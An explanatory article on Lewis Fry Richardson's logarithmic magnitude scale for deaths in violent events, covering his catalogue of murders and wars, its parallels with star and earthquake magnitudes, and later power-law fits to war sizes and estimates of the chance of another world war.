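# Logarithmic scales for grading deadly events, from murders to human extinction

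## What is a logarithmic scale of deaths?

A logarithmic scale of deaths grades an event by the number of factors of ten in its death toll, so that a murder, a massacre and a world war all get numbers between 0 and 10. The idea goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British meteorologist who came from a Quaker family and drove an ambulance in France during the First World War. From about 1940 until his death, he compiled a list of deliberate killings of every size. He called them deadly quarrels, and he called the grade of each one its magnitude.

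Three events show the difficulty he faced. The murder of Abraham Lincoln in 1865 took one life. The attacks of 11 September 2001 in the United States killed 2,977 people, not counting the 19 hijackers. The Second World War caused 16,634,907 battle deaths (deaths directly from the fighting), according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The paper takes its figures from Correlates of War, a database that the political scientist J. David Singer began in the 1960s. The war's exact toll is unknown, but its rough size is enough here.

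On a linear chart, equal distances stand for equal numbers of deaths. If the bar for the Second World War is one metre tall, the bar for 11 September is less than a fifth of a millimetre, and the bar for Lincoln's assassination is about 60 nanometres, too small to see with an ordinary light microscope. If Lincoln's bar is one millimetre tall instead, the bar for the war is 16.6 kilometres, nearly twice the height of Everest. On a logarithmic axis where each centimetre stands for a tenfold increase in deaths, Lincoln's assassination is at 0 centimetres, 11 September at 3.5 and the Second World War at 7.2.

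### The formula

The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Numbers that fall between whole powers of ten have fractional logarithms: 300 lies between 100 and 1,000, and its logarithm is 2.48. Richardson's magnitude is this operation applied to a death toll:

M = log10(D)

Richardson's scale defines the magnitude of a deadly event as M = log₁₀ D, where D is the number of people the event kills. His *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels, 1809-1949* (1984), a dataset that an archive still distributes, uses the same definition and has magnitudes from 2.50 to 7.50.

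| Deaths (D) | Magnitude (M) | Example of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a murder with one victim |
| 10 | 1 | a small massacre |
| 300 | about 2.5 | the smallest quarrels in the archived data |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | a very large war |
| 8,300,000,000 | 9.92 | everyone now alive, roughly |

The last row is the top of the scale, which depends on the world's population. In *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002), the science writer Brian Hayes put a war that killed everyone at magnitude 9.8, or 6.3 billion deaths. The population has since grown by two billion, which raises the top of the scale by only a little more than 0.1.

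The University of Houston explains Richardson's magnitude as the number of digits after the first digit of the death toll, so a toll of 100,000 has magnitude 5. This shortcut needs no calculator, but it gives only the whole-number part of the magnitude. Tolls of 100 and 999 both get a 2, although the logarithm of 999 is just under 3.

An event of magnitude M has a death toll of D = 10^M. Magnitude 4.5, for example, is 10^4 × 10^0.5, or 10,000 × 3.16, which is about 31,600 deaths. Adding 0.3 to the magnitude roughly doubles the toll, and adding 0.5 slightly more than triples it. Magnitude 7 is 10 million deaths, so magnitude 7.3 is about 20 million.

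### Rough tolls and wide bands

One reason Richardson used a logarithmic scale was that his death counts were unreliable. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (1944), he claimed that within ten years of the end of the fighting, one can almost always establish the number of dead to within a factor of three. The logarithm of 3 is 0.48, so a toll three times too high or too low shifts the magnitude by just under half a unit. He therefore sorted quarrels into bands one unit wide, centred on whole numbers. His magnitude-4 band ran from 10^3.5 to 10^4.5 deaths, or about 3,200 to 31,600. By Hayes's calculation in American Scientist, the magnitude-6 band runs from 316,228 to 3,162,278 deaths.

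That is a very wide band. On a linear scale, the uncertainty would look hopelessly large for large wars and trivial for small ones, but on a logarithmic scale it is half a unit for both riots and world wars.

Richardson did not test there whether the factor of three is right. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), a study of war sizes, relies on almost the same tolerance. Its results assume that the recorded sizes are off by no more than half an order of magnitude, which is a factor of about 3.2. The study treats this as one of the "heroic assumptions" that comparisons between wars require, partly because the recorded tolls may mix deaths from fighting with indirect deaths. The half unit is therefore best read as a working assumption about the records. Using logarithms makes an error of that size less of a problem, but it doesn't ensure that the error is no larger.

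On a logarithmic scale, the middle of a range is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the low and high numbers multiplied together. Suppose the low estimate for a year of war is 1,000 deaths and the high estimate is 100,000. The geometric mean is 10,000, ten times the low estimate and a tenth of the high one, and its magnitude of 4 is halfway between their magnitudes of 3 and 5. The ordinary average is 50,500, about fifty times the low estimate but only about half the high one. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the low and high estimates when its source gives no best estimate for a year's battle deaths, because it analyzes proportional changes throughout.

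### Why magnitudes do not add

Each step up the scale multiplies the death toll by ten, so going from magnitude 2 to 3 means 900 more deaths, and going from 6 to 7 means nine million more. Ten raised to the difference between two magnitudes is the ratio of their death tolls. The Second World War has a magnitude of 7.22, counting battle deaths, and 11 September has a magnitude of 3.47. The difference is 3.75, so the war killed about 10^3.75, or 5,600, times as many people.

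The magnitudes of separate events can't be added to get the magnitude of their combined death toll, because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers behind them. Two wars of magnitude 6 kill two million people in total, and the logarithm of two million is 6.3. Adding the magnitudes would give 12, which corresponds to a trillion deaths, about 120 times the number of people alive. It takes ten wars of magnitude 6 to kill as many people as one war of magnitude 7. Adding a small event to a large one barely changes the magnitude. If a war killed a million people, including a separate massacre of 1,000 would raise the total from 6 to 6.0004.

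Averaging magnitudes is misleading in the same way. The mean magnitude of a murder (0) and a war that kills a million (6) is 3, which corresponds to 1,000 deaths, but the mean toll of the two events is about 500,000. Calculating the total or average number of deaths requires converting each magnitude back into deaths first.

The same property applies to lives saved. Halving a death toll lowers its magnitude by 0.3, whether that means saving five people out of ten or saving more than eight million in a war the size of the Second World War. At the top of the scale, the last 0.3 of a unit represents the deaths of half of humanity.

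### Events that kill nobody

An event with no deaths has no magnitude, because no power of ten equals zero. Lower powers only give smaller fractions, such as 0.1 for ten to the power of −1 and 0.01 for ten to the power of −2. The scale therefore leaves out a bomb that fails to go off or a crisis that ends in a treaty, even if it came close to killing thousands.

Magnitude 0 means one death, though it is easy to misread as "nothing happened". Charles Richter, the American seismologist behind the earthquake scale, addressed the same misunderstanding in a footnote to *An Instrumental Earthquake Magnitude Scale* (Richter, 1935), which explains that 0 on his scale is a standard small shock, not the absence of one. Earthquake magnitudes can be negative because the ground can shake less than it does in Richter's standard shock, but the death scale starts at 0 because a deadly event kills at least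 one person.

One workaround is to add 1 to every toll before taking the logarithm. An event without deaths then scores 0, but a single murder scores 0.30 instead of 0, and whole magnitudes no longer match powers of ten at the bottom of the scale. For large wars, the extra 1 makes no visible difference. Unknown tolls are a separate problem, because a score of 0 would mean one death on the scale without the added 1. GDELT Cloud, a commercial service that grades news events from 0 to 10, leaves the field empty when it can't establish an event's intensity, according to its documentation.

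### Stars and earthquakes

Richardson took the idea of magnitude from astronomy, as Hayes recounts in American Scientist. Around 120 BC, the Greek astronomer Hipparchus sorted the stars visible to the naked eye into six classes, with the brightest in the first. According to Starlink's *Magnitudes*, he divided the evening twilight into six equal parts and classed each star by the part in which it came into view. In 1856 Norman Pogson gave the classes a strict logarithmic definition. *Magnitude systems in old star catalogues* (2003) traces this definition back to Ptolemy's catalogue.

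The modern formula for magnitude, as UNLV (the University of Nevada, Las Vegas) teaches it, is −2.5 × log10(I) plus a constant, where I is the intensity of the light. A star 100 times brighter than another therefore has a magnitude lower by 5, and one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. The minus sign keeps Hipparchus's order, with the brightest stars at the low end. Astronomers accept the reversed order partly because the scale compresses such a large range. LibreTexts' *The Magnitude Scale* notes that the Sun is over six trillion times brighter than the faintest star the eye can see, a ratio equal to about 32 magnitudes. Richardson kept the word "magnitude" and the logarithm but dropped the 2.5 and the minus sign, so a larger number on his scale means more deaths.

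Richter also took the word "magnitude" from astronomy. He credited his "amateur interest in astronomy" in an interview that Today in Science History's *Richter Scale Quotes* reproduces. His magnitude is the logarithm of the largest swing, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre), that a standard seismometer would record 100 kilometres from the epicentre. Richter supplied a table of corrections for seismometers at other distances. In his worked example, a seismometer 225 kilometres away records a swing of 5 millimetres. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70, and subtracting the table's entry for that distance, −3.68, gives a magnitude of 4.38.

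Brightness and ground motion are physical quantities that an instrument can measure whether or not anyone gets hurt. Many Californian shocks happened under desert or sea, so Richter wanted a grade free of "the accidental circumstances of reported effects". The U.S. Geological Survey (1989) notes in *The Richter Magnitude Scale* that an earthquake that kills many people in a crowded district can have the same magnitude as one that only frightens wildlife. Richardson's scale would grade the first earthquake by its death toll and leave the second ungraded because it killed no one.

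A death toll is a reported effect that depends on who counted and whom they included. Hayes writes that Richardson left out famine and disease because their causes are too hard to disentangle. But in his 1944 paper, Richardson counted people who starved in a siege and soldiers who died of disease or exposure on campaign, though not civilians who died in epidemics far from the fighting. Hayes asks whether the First World War caused the influenza of 1918–1919. That pandemic killed tens of millions of people, so attributing it to the war would raise the war's magnitude by several tenths of a unit.

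Seismologists have a milder form of this trouble when they estimate an earthquake's energy, because they can go back to the seismogram, while historians of war have no such record. Richter assumed in 1935 that energy grows with the square of the recorded swing, which makes one unit of magnitude a hundredfold increase in energy; the Geological Survey's later figure is about 31-fold. The recorded swings were the same under either assumption. In an interview that appears in Bellis's *Charles Richter, Inventor of the Richter Magnitude Scale*, Richter explained that he had tied magnitude to the instrument because energy has to be derived from theory.

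In the same interview Richter insisted that his scale has no upper limit. He said the largest earthquakes reach about 9 because of the Earth's own limits. Richardson's formula has no upper limit either, but the death toll it measures can't exceed the number of people alive.

### Ranks and measurements

Hipparchus's classes were an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without fixing the distance between them. A first-class star is brighter than a second-class star, and a second-class star is brighter than a third, but you can't tell from the classes alone whether the two gaps are equal. Pogson made the scale a measured one, in which every step is the same ratio of light. Richardson's scale is measured in the same sense. A decent way to tell the two kinds apart is to check whether a grade can be converted back into a quantity, as Richardson's magnitude of 6 can be converted into a million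 deaths.

Ranks can happen to be evenly spaced. *Magnitude systems in old star catalogues* compared naked-eye grades from seven historical catalogues with the light of the stars, and a logarithmic rule fitted them much better than the power law that psychologists had proposed for human senses. Discovering this required independent measurements of the starlight. Similarly, Richter would have settled for "large, medium, and small", an ordinal scale with three levels, but his seismometers turned out to support fifteen distinct grades.

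Logarithmic scales and ladders of ranked levels are easy to confuse when both use numbers. GDELT Cloud grades armed conflict with a formula based on the logarithm of deaths, but it grades economic events, natural hazards and verbal disputes by placing each on a ladder of ranked levels. All four use the range from 0 to 10. The conflict formula was not used for any of the 59 events in a sample of the company's data. In its documentation, the company warns customers against comparing grades across ladders, since a verbal dispute and a natural hazard can both score 7 but differ in intensity. A level on such a ladder can be placed on Richardson's scale only if its definition includes a number of deaths.

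## What did Richardson find when he put murders and wars on one scale?

Richardson found that the two world wars had killed more people than all the other quarrels in his catalogue together, and that murders were the next deadliest group. He also found that quarrels become rarer as they become deadlier, and that wars break out about as irregularly as factory accidents. He compared killings by the number of people who died, regardless of what the killings were called.

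Richardson's pacifism had shaped his career long before he started the catalogue. According to MacTutor's *Lewis Fry Richardson*, he registered as a conscientious objector in the First World War, which permanently excluded him from university posts. In 1920 he resigned from the Meteorological Office because it had become part of the Air Ministry. In 1940, aged 59, he retired from a college in Paisley, Scotland, to do research full time. According to Ashford's *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, no publisher would take the resulting books, so he issued them himself on microfilm. *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* was printed in 1960, seven years after his death. One of its two editors was Quincy Wright of the University of Chicago, whose own list of wars Richardson had criticised in 1944.

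### Counting the dead instead of defining war

Wright's list, published in 1942, included hostilities that had the legal status of war or involved more than 50,000 troops. It also included smaller incidents with important legal results, such as the creation of a state or a transfer of territory. Richardson objected that legality and political importance are "always matters of opinion" and that people can dispute them forever. He admitted that governments lie about death tolls, but he thought historians could usually get close to the true number.

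In his 1944 paper, Richardson counted dead soldiers and civilians on both sides. He included people killed in the fighting, drowned by enemy action or poisoned by gas, and those who later died of their wounds. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, quotes the shorter definition in the 1960 book as "any quarrel which caused death to humans". This includes murders, banditry, mutinies and insurrections but excludes accidents and earthquakes. It also excludes indirect deaths from famine and disease, some of which Richardson had counted in 1944.

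This definition includes violent deaths that a catalogue of wars can miss because they didn't happen in a war. Richardson's list of conflicts with about a million deaths includes the communal riots in India between 1946 and 1948, which he put at half a million deaths or more. *Power Laws, Scaling, and Fractals*, by Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky, uses the Correlates of War data to list the 24 deadliest international and civil wars since 1816. The riots aren't on that list, although its smallest war killed only 204,313 people.

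### What an error of a factor of three does

Richardson's tolerance of a factor of three is less than half a unit of magnitude. He called it small compared with the range of death tolls, which spans more than seven units.

Richardson's own example was the number of Union army deaths in the American Civil War. Gleditsch reports the three estimates that Richardson compared: 359,528, 279,376 and 166,623. The highest is more than twice the lowest, but their logarithms are 5.6, 5.4 and 5.2, which Richardson took as evidence of "their substantial agreement". The raw numbers also look far more exact than they are, since each is given to the single death even though the estimates differ by tens of thousands.

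The error matters more when quarrels are sorted into bands. A quarrel in the middle of a band stays there even if its toll is off by a factor of three, but one near the edge can move. The boundary between the magnitude-5 and magnitude-6 bands is at 316,228 deaths, so the highest Union estimate would belong in band 6 and the other two in band 5. Richardson put the Great War in La Plata, which Paraguay fought against its neighbours from 1865 to 1870, in band 6, with at least half a million deaths. The Correlates of War figure is 310,000, which puts the war at the very top of band 5. The two tolls agree to within a factor of three, as Richardson's rule requires, but using the lower one would remove one of only seven entries in band 6.

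### How he built the catalogue

The catalogue covers about 1820 to 1950 and contains 315 conflicts of magnitude 2.5 or more, or at least about 300 deaths each. Richardson found them by reading histories, starting with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and moving on to specialised works. He listed civil and international wars together because he thought the distinction was often unclear.

Most later readers know the list in a tidied form. The political scientist David Wilkinson reanalysed it in 1980, in a study reissued as *Deadly Quarrels* (Wilkinson, 2018). According to the publisher's description of the reissue, researchers on the causes of war had yet to fully systematise and absorb Richardson's archive. The counts and death totals below come from Hayes's article in American Scientist, which relied on Wilkinson's version of the list.

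Richardson used national crime reports for murders. The range between murders and wars gave him the most trouble, because riots, raids and minor uprisings were too small and frequent for historians to record and too political for criminologists. He filled the gap by interpolating and extrapolating, and he acknowledged that his results there were weak and incomplete.

*Mathematical Models for the Genesis of War* (Harsanyi, 1962), a review of the 1960 books, notes that Richardson based some estimates on the sizes of street gangs in Chicago during the Great Depression and of raiding bands in Manchukuo under Japanese occupation. These probably helped fill the gap between murders and wars. But estimating deaths from the number of members in a gang requires a further assumption about how many people gangs of each size kill.

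### Where the deaths fell

Richardson's lowest band, magnitude 0, goes up to 10^0.5, or 3.16 deaths, so it covers quarrels that killed one, two or three people. The table compares it with the other bands. The first and last death totals come from Hayes's article, and the middle one is the remainder after subtracting those two from a total of about 60 million.

| Magnitude band | Deaths per quarrel | Quarrels | Total deaths | Share |
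|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 3.2 to 9.7 million | 9.7 million | about 16% |
| 1 to 6 | 4 to about 3.2 million | thousands | about 14 million | about 24% |
| 7 | over 3.2 million | 2 | about 36 million | about 60% |

The two quarrels in the last row are the world wars. The seven in band 6 killed between half a million and about 2 million people each. They were the Indian riots, the war in La Plata, the Taiping Rebellion in China, the American Civil War, the fighting that followed the Bolshevik Revolution, the first war between the Chinese government and the Communists, and the Spanish Civil War. Together, these seven must have killed at least 5 million people. That leaves at most about 9 million deaths for the other 306 listed conflicts and all the smaller riots, raids and massacres.

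Murders caused 9.7 million deaths over 130 years, or about 75,000 a year, because there were millions of them. Leaving out one murder would barely change the combined total for murders and wars, but leaving out one world war would lower it by millions.

The 60% share is much less certain than the magnitudes behind it. If Richardson's toll for the world wars were three times too high, the wars would have killed 12 million people, and their share would fall to a third. If it were three times too low, they would have killed 108 million, and their share would rise to 82%. A threefold error changes a magnitude by less than half a unit, but it can make the two wars' share of all the deaths either a minority or a large majority.

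The Correlates of War figures also suggest that the two world wars caused most of the deaths, at least among large wars. They put the two wars' battle deaths at 25.2 million, which is about 30% fewer than Richardson's toll but still 65% of the deaths in the 24 wars that Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky list. That share is not strictly comparable with Richardson's, because it leaves out murders and smaller wars.

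### How quickly quarrels become rarer

Richardson published his result on frequency and magnitude in 1948. Gleditsch describes it as a power law in which the frequency of wars that kill x people is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Horgan's *The Statistics of Lovers’ Quarrels* (2024) reproduces such a chart from the 1960 book, with dots at the top left for quarrels that killed one person and dashes for the wars.

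The slope for wars can be estimated from three of Richardson's bands. He listed 63 quarrels in band 4, seven in band 6 and two in band 7. Between bands 4 and 7, three units of magnitude apart, the count falls about 32-fold, or by a factor of 3.2 per unit. The logarithm of 3.2 is about 0.5, so the slope is about −0.5. This estimate is rough, partly because the count for band 4 stops in 1929 and the others run to about 1950. Scaling up the 63 to the longer period changes the slope only to −0.52, a difference too small to measure with just two wars in the top band.

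This slope corresponds to an α of about 1.5. Each band covers a range of death tolls ten times as wide as the band below. The number of quarrels per band falls by a factor of 3.2, so the number per unit of death toll falls by a factor of 32, or about 10^1.5.

If the rule holds, a conflict that has killed 10,000 people has about a one-in-three chance of going on to kill 100,000, and one that has killed 100,000 has the same chance of reaching a million. The rule also explains why the largest wars account for most of the deaths. Each step up the scale has about a third as many wars, but each war kills ten times as many people, so total deaths roughly triple.

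A 1963 paper, *Stochastic Models for the Duration and Magnitude of a “Deadly Quarrel”*, modeled the size of a war using the probabilities, in each short interval, that one more person dies and that the war stops. If the chance of stopping after each death were constant, wars far larger than the average would almost never happen. For α to be 1.5, that chance has to shrink as the toll grows, from about 1 in 20,000 per death when a war has killed 10,000 people to about 1 in 2 million when it has killed a million.

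However, the line for wars does not extend to murders. If the number of quarrels kept rising by a factor of 3.2 with each band down from the 63 at magnitude 4, there would be about 6,300 at magnitude 0, but the catalogue has at least 3.2 million. A single line from the murders to the world wars would require roughly 900 to 1,500 quarrels in band 4, and it is hard to believe that Richardson missed more than nine-tenths of the conflicts that killed thousands of people. The line must be much steeper between bands 0 and 4, where the number of quarrels falls by an average factor of 14 to 20 per band.

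That bend also explains why the middle of the catalogue has relatively few deaths. When the number of quarrels falls more than tenfold per unit of magnitude, total deaths also fall, because each quarrel kills only ten times as many people. Among wars, the number falls less than tenfold per unit, so total deaths rise again. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* reports that modern tests with better data largely support Richardson on wars between states. His claims about homicide now get little attention.

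### When wars break out

Richardson also tested whether wars start at random, using the Poisson law, which gives the number of rare events to expect in each period if they happen independently and at a constant average rate. Wright's list had 299 outbreaks in the 432 years from 1500 to 1931. The law predicted about 216 years without an outbreak, 150 with one and 52 with two, and Richardson counted 223, 142 and 48. His own quarrels of magnitude 4 fitted even better, and so did the dates on which they ended. He found no steady rise or fall in the number of wars, with 143 outbreaks in the first half of the period and 156 in the second. Wars looked random from year to year, but the underlying rate changed over the generations. When he divided the same years into 54-year blocks, the law failed, with only 16 outbreaks from 1716 to 1769 and 54 from 1824 to 1877.

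### One war or five?

A count of wars depends on where one war stops and another starts. Many wars merge, split or have no clear beginning, which Richardson summed up as "Thinginess fails". He met this problem as soon as he used Wright's list, which gave four of the largest wars both as wholes and as parts. To make the wars less unequal in size, he kept all the parts and dropped the wholes, except for two wholes that began before any of their parts. Under this method, he counted the First World War as five wars.

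Splitting a war into parts may be acceptable for a test of timing, although the parts are hardly independent events. The year 1914 has four outbreaks in his table, a number that only three other years reach. Splitting would do far more damage in a study of sizes. The First World War caused about 8.6 million battle deaths by the Correlates of War count. Five equal parts would have 1.7 million deaths each, or magnitude 6.2. Band 7 would then have one war instead of two, and band 6 would have twelve instead of seven, so the drop between the two bands would be twelvefold instead of 3.5-fold, even though the total number of deaths would be the same. Richardson kept the war whole in his own catalogue.

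Merging wars has the opposite effect. The Correlates of War data list the war between China and Japan that began in 1937 separately from the Second World War, with a million deaths. Merging the two would raise the Second World War's magnitude by less than 0.03 but remove an entry from band 6. A rule for merging wars therefore affects the number of medium-sized wars much more than the magnitude of the largest.

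The archived version of Richardson's data splits wars into 779 entries, each for one pair of opponents, so a war between two alliances appears many times. Each pair that fought in the Second World War has a magnitude of 7.50. Converting the entries back into deaths and adding them up would therefore count the same dead repeatedly. The pairs are useful for studying whether opponents shared a religion or a language, which was one of Richardson's main interests.

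Leaving out famine and distant epidemics causes a different problem, because it lowers the tolls. A war that kills 100,000 people in battle and 900,000 through famine is magnitude 5 under Richardson's rule and magnitude 6 if the famine counts. That difference is twice the error he allowed for. His factor of three covers disagreement about how many people died in the ways he counted, not the deaths he left out.

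### Are murder and war the same kind of thing?

Richardson expected readers to object to listing murders alongside wars, on the grounds that murder is a selfish crime and war a heroic adventure. He replied that one large group of people can condemn a killing as murder while another praises it as legitimate war. His examples were Ireland in 1921 and Palestine at the time he was writing.

If the two sides in Ireland couldn't agree on which killings were murders, a statistician who sorted killings by that label would have to take a side. This is a good reason to keep moral labels out of the definition. But leaving them out doesn't show that murders and wars have the same causes or follow the same law. The bend in Richardson's figures suggests that they don't, unless the estimates for the middle range are wrong.

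Gleditsch points out that researchers explain both crime and war by motive and opportunity, even though they usually study the two separately. He also describes a dispute over Mexico that shows how much the grouping matters. In 2017 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London, ranked Mexico's conflict as the second deadliest of 2016, after Syria's. The institute counted all or most of the country's 23,000 murders as part of a conflict over organised crime. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project, counted only deaths in fighting between organised groups, about 1,300.

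On Richardson's scale, Mexico has a single quarrel of magnitude 4.4 by the first figure and 3.1 by the second. Counting each murder separately gives thousands of quarrels of magnitude 0. All three results depend on which killings are grouped together. Richardson left out legality and political importance, but he still had to decide which killings belonged to the same quarrel before he could take a logarithm.

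### How reviewers received the book

Early reviews ranged from admiring to dismissive. In *Science* in 1960, Paul Kecskemeti called the work "monumental" and a landmark in the effort to describe complex social situations mathematically. Ian Sutherland called it a "remarkable pioneering achievement" in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1962. David Gold, in the *American Sociological Review*, admired Richardson's "bold imagination" but thought the science superficial. Amitai Etzioni was harsher, calling the work a "poor" use of mathematical models in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Several of these reviewers were also judging *Arms and Insecurity*, the companion volume on Richardson's equations for arms races, so their complaints about mathematical modelling don't all apply to the catalogue.

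The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport complained, in a passage that MacTutor quotes, that the huge analysis had produced "hardly anything" new about the causes of war, unless one counts the refutation of established beliefs. Richardson had held some of those beliefs himself. He had spent years on the theory of arms races, but he found evidence of one before only 13 of his 315 conflicts. He also supported Esperanto, though he found no sign in his data that a common language makes war less likely.

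## Do deaths in wars follow a power law?

Battle deaths in wars between states fit a power law well, but only for wars that killed more than about 7,000 people. When civil and colonial wars are included, a curve that predicts far fewer of the largest wars fits about as well as a power law. Statisticians disagree about whether the exponent changed after the Second World War. If it changed as much as one estimate suggests, the chance of another war of that size within a century falls from more than a third to a few percent.

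### The formula on the magnitude scale

A power law fitted to war sizes applies only above a lower cutoff, x_min. With the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the probability density at a toll of x deaths is

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(−α)

and the share of wars that kill at least x people is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

The exponent of the cumulative curve is one less than that of the probability density, so papers that report 0.53 and 1.53 may be describing the same wars.

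The reasoning that gave about 1.5 for Richardson's wars works for any exponent α. For each unit increase in magnitude, the number of events falls by a factor of 10^(α − 1), and the total deaths in the band change by a factor of 10^(2 − α).

| Exponent α | Events become rarer, per unit, by a factor of | Deaths in the band change, per unit, by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.53 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
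| 1.74 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 1.93 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 2.00 | 10 | 1 |
| 2.50 | 32 | 0.3 |

If the power law has an exponent of 2, every band of the scale has the same total number of deaths. Below 2, the largest events kill the most people in total, and above 2, the small ones do. Whole wars have an exponent below 2, while the separate attacks and battles within a war have exponents near 2.5, according to *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019).

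### Why the average is infinite

The theoretical mean of a power law is infinite when α is 2 or less. The mean is the sum of each band's share of events multiplied by that band's typical toll, and each band contributes 10^(2 − α) times as much as the band below it. When α is 1.53, the contributions roughly triple from one band to the next, and when α is 2, they stay the same size, so in both cases the sum grows without limit. When α is above 2, the contributions shrink by a constant factor and the sum converges.

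No war can kill infinitely many people, so the average death toll must be finite. But it depends almost entirely on the largest war the calculation allows. With α at 1.53 and a lower cutoff of 7,061 deaths, capping wars at the size of the Second World War gives an average of about 300,000 deaths. A cap ten times higher gives about 900,000.

Averages from real wars are just as unstable. The 38 interstate wars since 1946 averaged 93,334 battle deaths, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. One more war the size of the Second World War would raise that average to about 517,000.

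*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, illustrates power laws with people's heights. Suppose Americans kept their average height of about 1.7 metres but their heights followed a power law. Some 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If these people stood in a random line, there would be long runs of tiny people between the giants. A few quiet decades between large wars could likewise be due to chance, which is why trends in war are so hard to establish.

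### How to estimate the exponent

The traditional method is to rank the wars by size, plot rank against deaths on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. But many curves other than a power law look nearly straight over the range of the data. The points also line up better than independent observations would, because each rank counts almost the same wars as the next.

González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, shows that a close straight-line fit is weak evidence of a power law. His straight lines explained more than 90% of the variation in every data set he tried, including one for each of the 22 years of armed conflicts from 1989 to 2010, but a stricter test rejected the power law in 8 of those years. He also warns that the line's slope can have a large systematic error. *Estimating the number of casualties in the American Indian war* (2017) relays a similar warning that many reported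 power laws are highly suspect.

The stricter test belongs to a method that Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published in 2009. It estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α that makes the observed tolls most probable. For n wars above the cutoff, the answer is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

where x_i is the toll of each war. In magnitudes, α is 1 plus 0.434 divided by the average distance of the wars above the cutoff. Wars that lie far above it on average give a low exponent, and wars that cluster just above it give a high one. Only ratios of tolls enter the formula. If historians had undercounted every war by the same factor of three, the cutoff would shift but α would stay the same.

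To find the cutoff, the statistician tries each observed toll in turn, estimates α for the wars above it and measures the largest gap between the real cumulative curve and the fitted one. The toll that gives the smallest gap becomes the cutoff. A cutoff that is too low includes wars that don't follow the law, which distorts the exponent, while one that is too high leaves few wars to estimate it from. The standard error of α is roughly (α − 1) divided by the square root of n, so with only the 24 wars on Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky's list of the deadliest conflicts, an exponent near 1.5 would have a standard error of about 0.1.

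Fitting a power law to any list of death tolls gives a value of α, even if the tolls don't follow a power law. The last step is therefore to test the fit by generating about a thousand artificial data sets from the fitted law. The p-value is the share of these that fit a power law worse than the real wars do. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend rejecting the power law if p is below 0.1. A high p-value means only that the law is plausible, and small samples seldom give a low p-value.

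### The fit for wars between states

Clauset applied this method to the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The best cutoff was 7,061 deaths, or magnitude 3.85, which 51 of the wars exceeded. For these wars, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* gives an α of 1.53 ± 0.07 and a p-value of 0.78, meaning that 78% of the artificial data sets fitted a power law worse than the real wars did.

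Readers can check the exponent with figures that the statistician Nils Lid Hjort published for the University of Oslo. In his figures, the 51 wars average 0.828 units of magnitude above the cutoff. Dividing 0.434 by 0.828 and adding 1 gives an exponent of 1.52. Richardson's much cruder data on three bands of large wars had implied about 1.5.

The other 44 wars don't fit the power law because the curve bends below the cutoff. Clauset suggests that different processes may produce these smaller wars. The cutoff is close to the median of 7,900 deaths, so the law describes only about half of the interstate wars on the list. Richardson's assumption that wars start at random at a constant rate also passes its test, but by a smaller margin. The gaps between the starts of wars give a p-value of 0.13, just above the threshold for rejection.

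González-Val recounts that in 2003 the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman also found strong support for a power law in interstate wars from 1820 to 1997, and built a simulation of war and state formation that produced the same pattern. The simulation was an early attempt to show how such a pattern could arise. Cederman's work came six years before the stricter method, so Clauset's fit is better evidence for the exponent.

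### The odds of another Second World War

The fit gives an estimate of the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. An interstate war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 times per century. Of the 95 wars, 51 exceeded the cutoff, so about 28 of the 52 expected in a century should too. The Second World War's toll is 2,356 times the cutoff, and 2,356^(−0.53) is 0.0163, so about one in 61 of the wars above the cutoff should be at least that deadly.

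Multiplying 28 by 0.0163 gives 0.46 expected wars per century. If the wars occur independently, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−0.46), or about 37%.

Clauset's own estimate is 43%, give or take one percentage point. He drew many random samples from the list of wars, fitted a model to each and combined the results, rather than relying on a single best estimate. This probably explains why his figure is higher than 37%, because lowering α raises the chance more than increasing α by the same amount reduces it. The chance is 55% if α is one standard error lower, at 1.46, and 23% if it is one standard error higher, at 1.60, which gives an average of 39%. Differences in the cutoff between samples may account for the rest of the gap.

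The one-point margin greatly understates the uncertainty, because the standard error of α alone moves the answer between 23% and 55%. The 37% and 43% estimates both also assume that future wars will follow the same distribution as past ones.

### The log-normal alternative

A log-normal distribution is a bell curve on the magnitude scale, so most events cluster around a middle magnitude and very small or very large ones are rare. Its upper tail can look like a power law over several units of magnitude. But with each further unit, the number of events falls by a growing factor under a log-normal and by a constant factor under a power law. A log-normal also has a finite mean. The choice between the two distributions matters mainly for the largest wars.

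González-Val compared the power law and the log-normal on 447 wars, pooling the 95 interstate wars with 190 wars inside states and 162 colonial and imperial wars. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with an α of 1.74 ± 0.11 above 9,540 deaths, but its p-value was only 0.18. The log-normal looked like a poor fit for the largest wars, but Vuong's test, which compares how probable the data are under each curve, gave no basis for preferring either (p = 0.49). In the yearly data from 1989 to 2010, the power law did not fit significantly better in any year.

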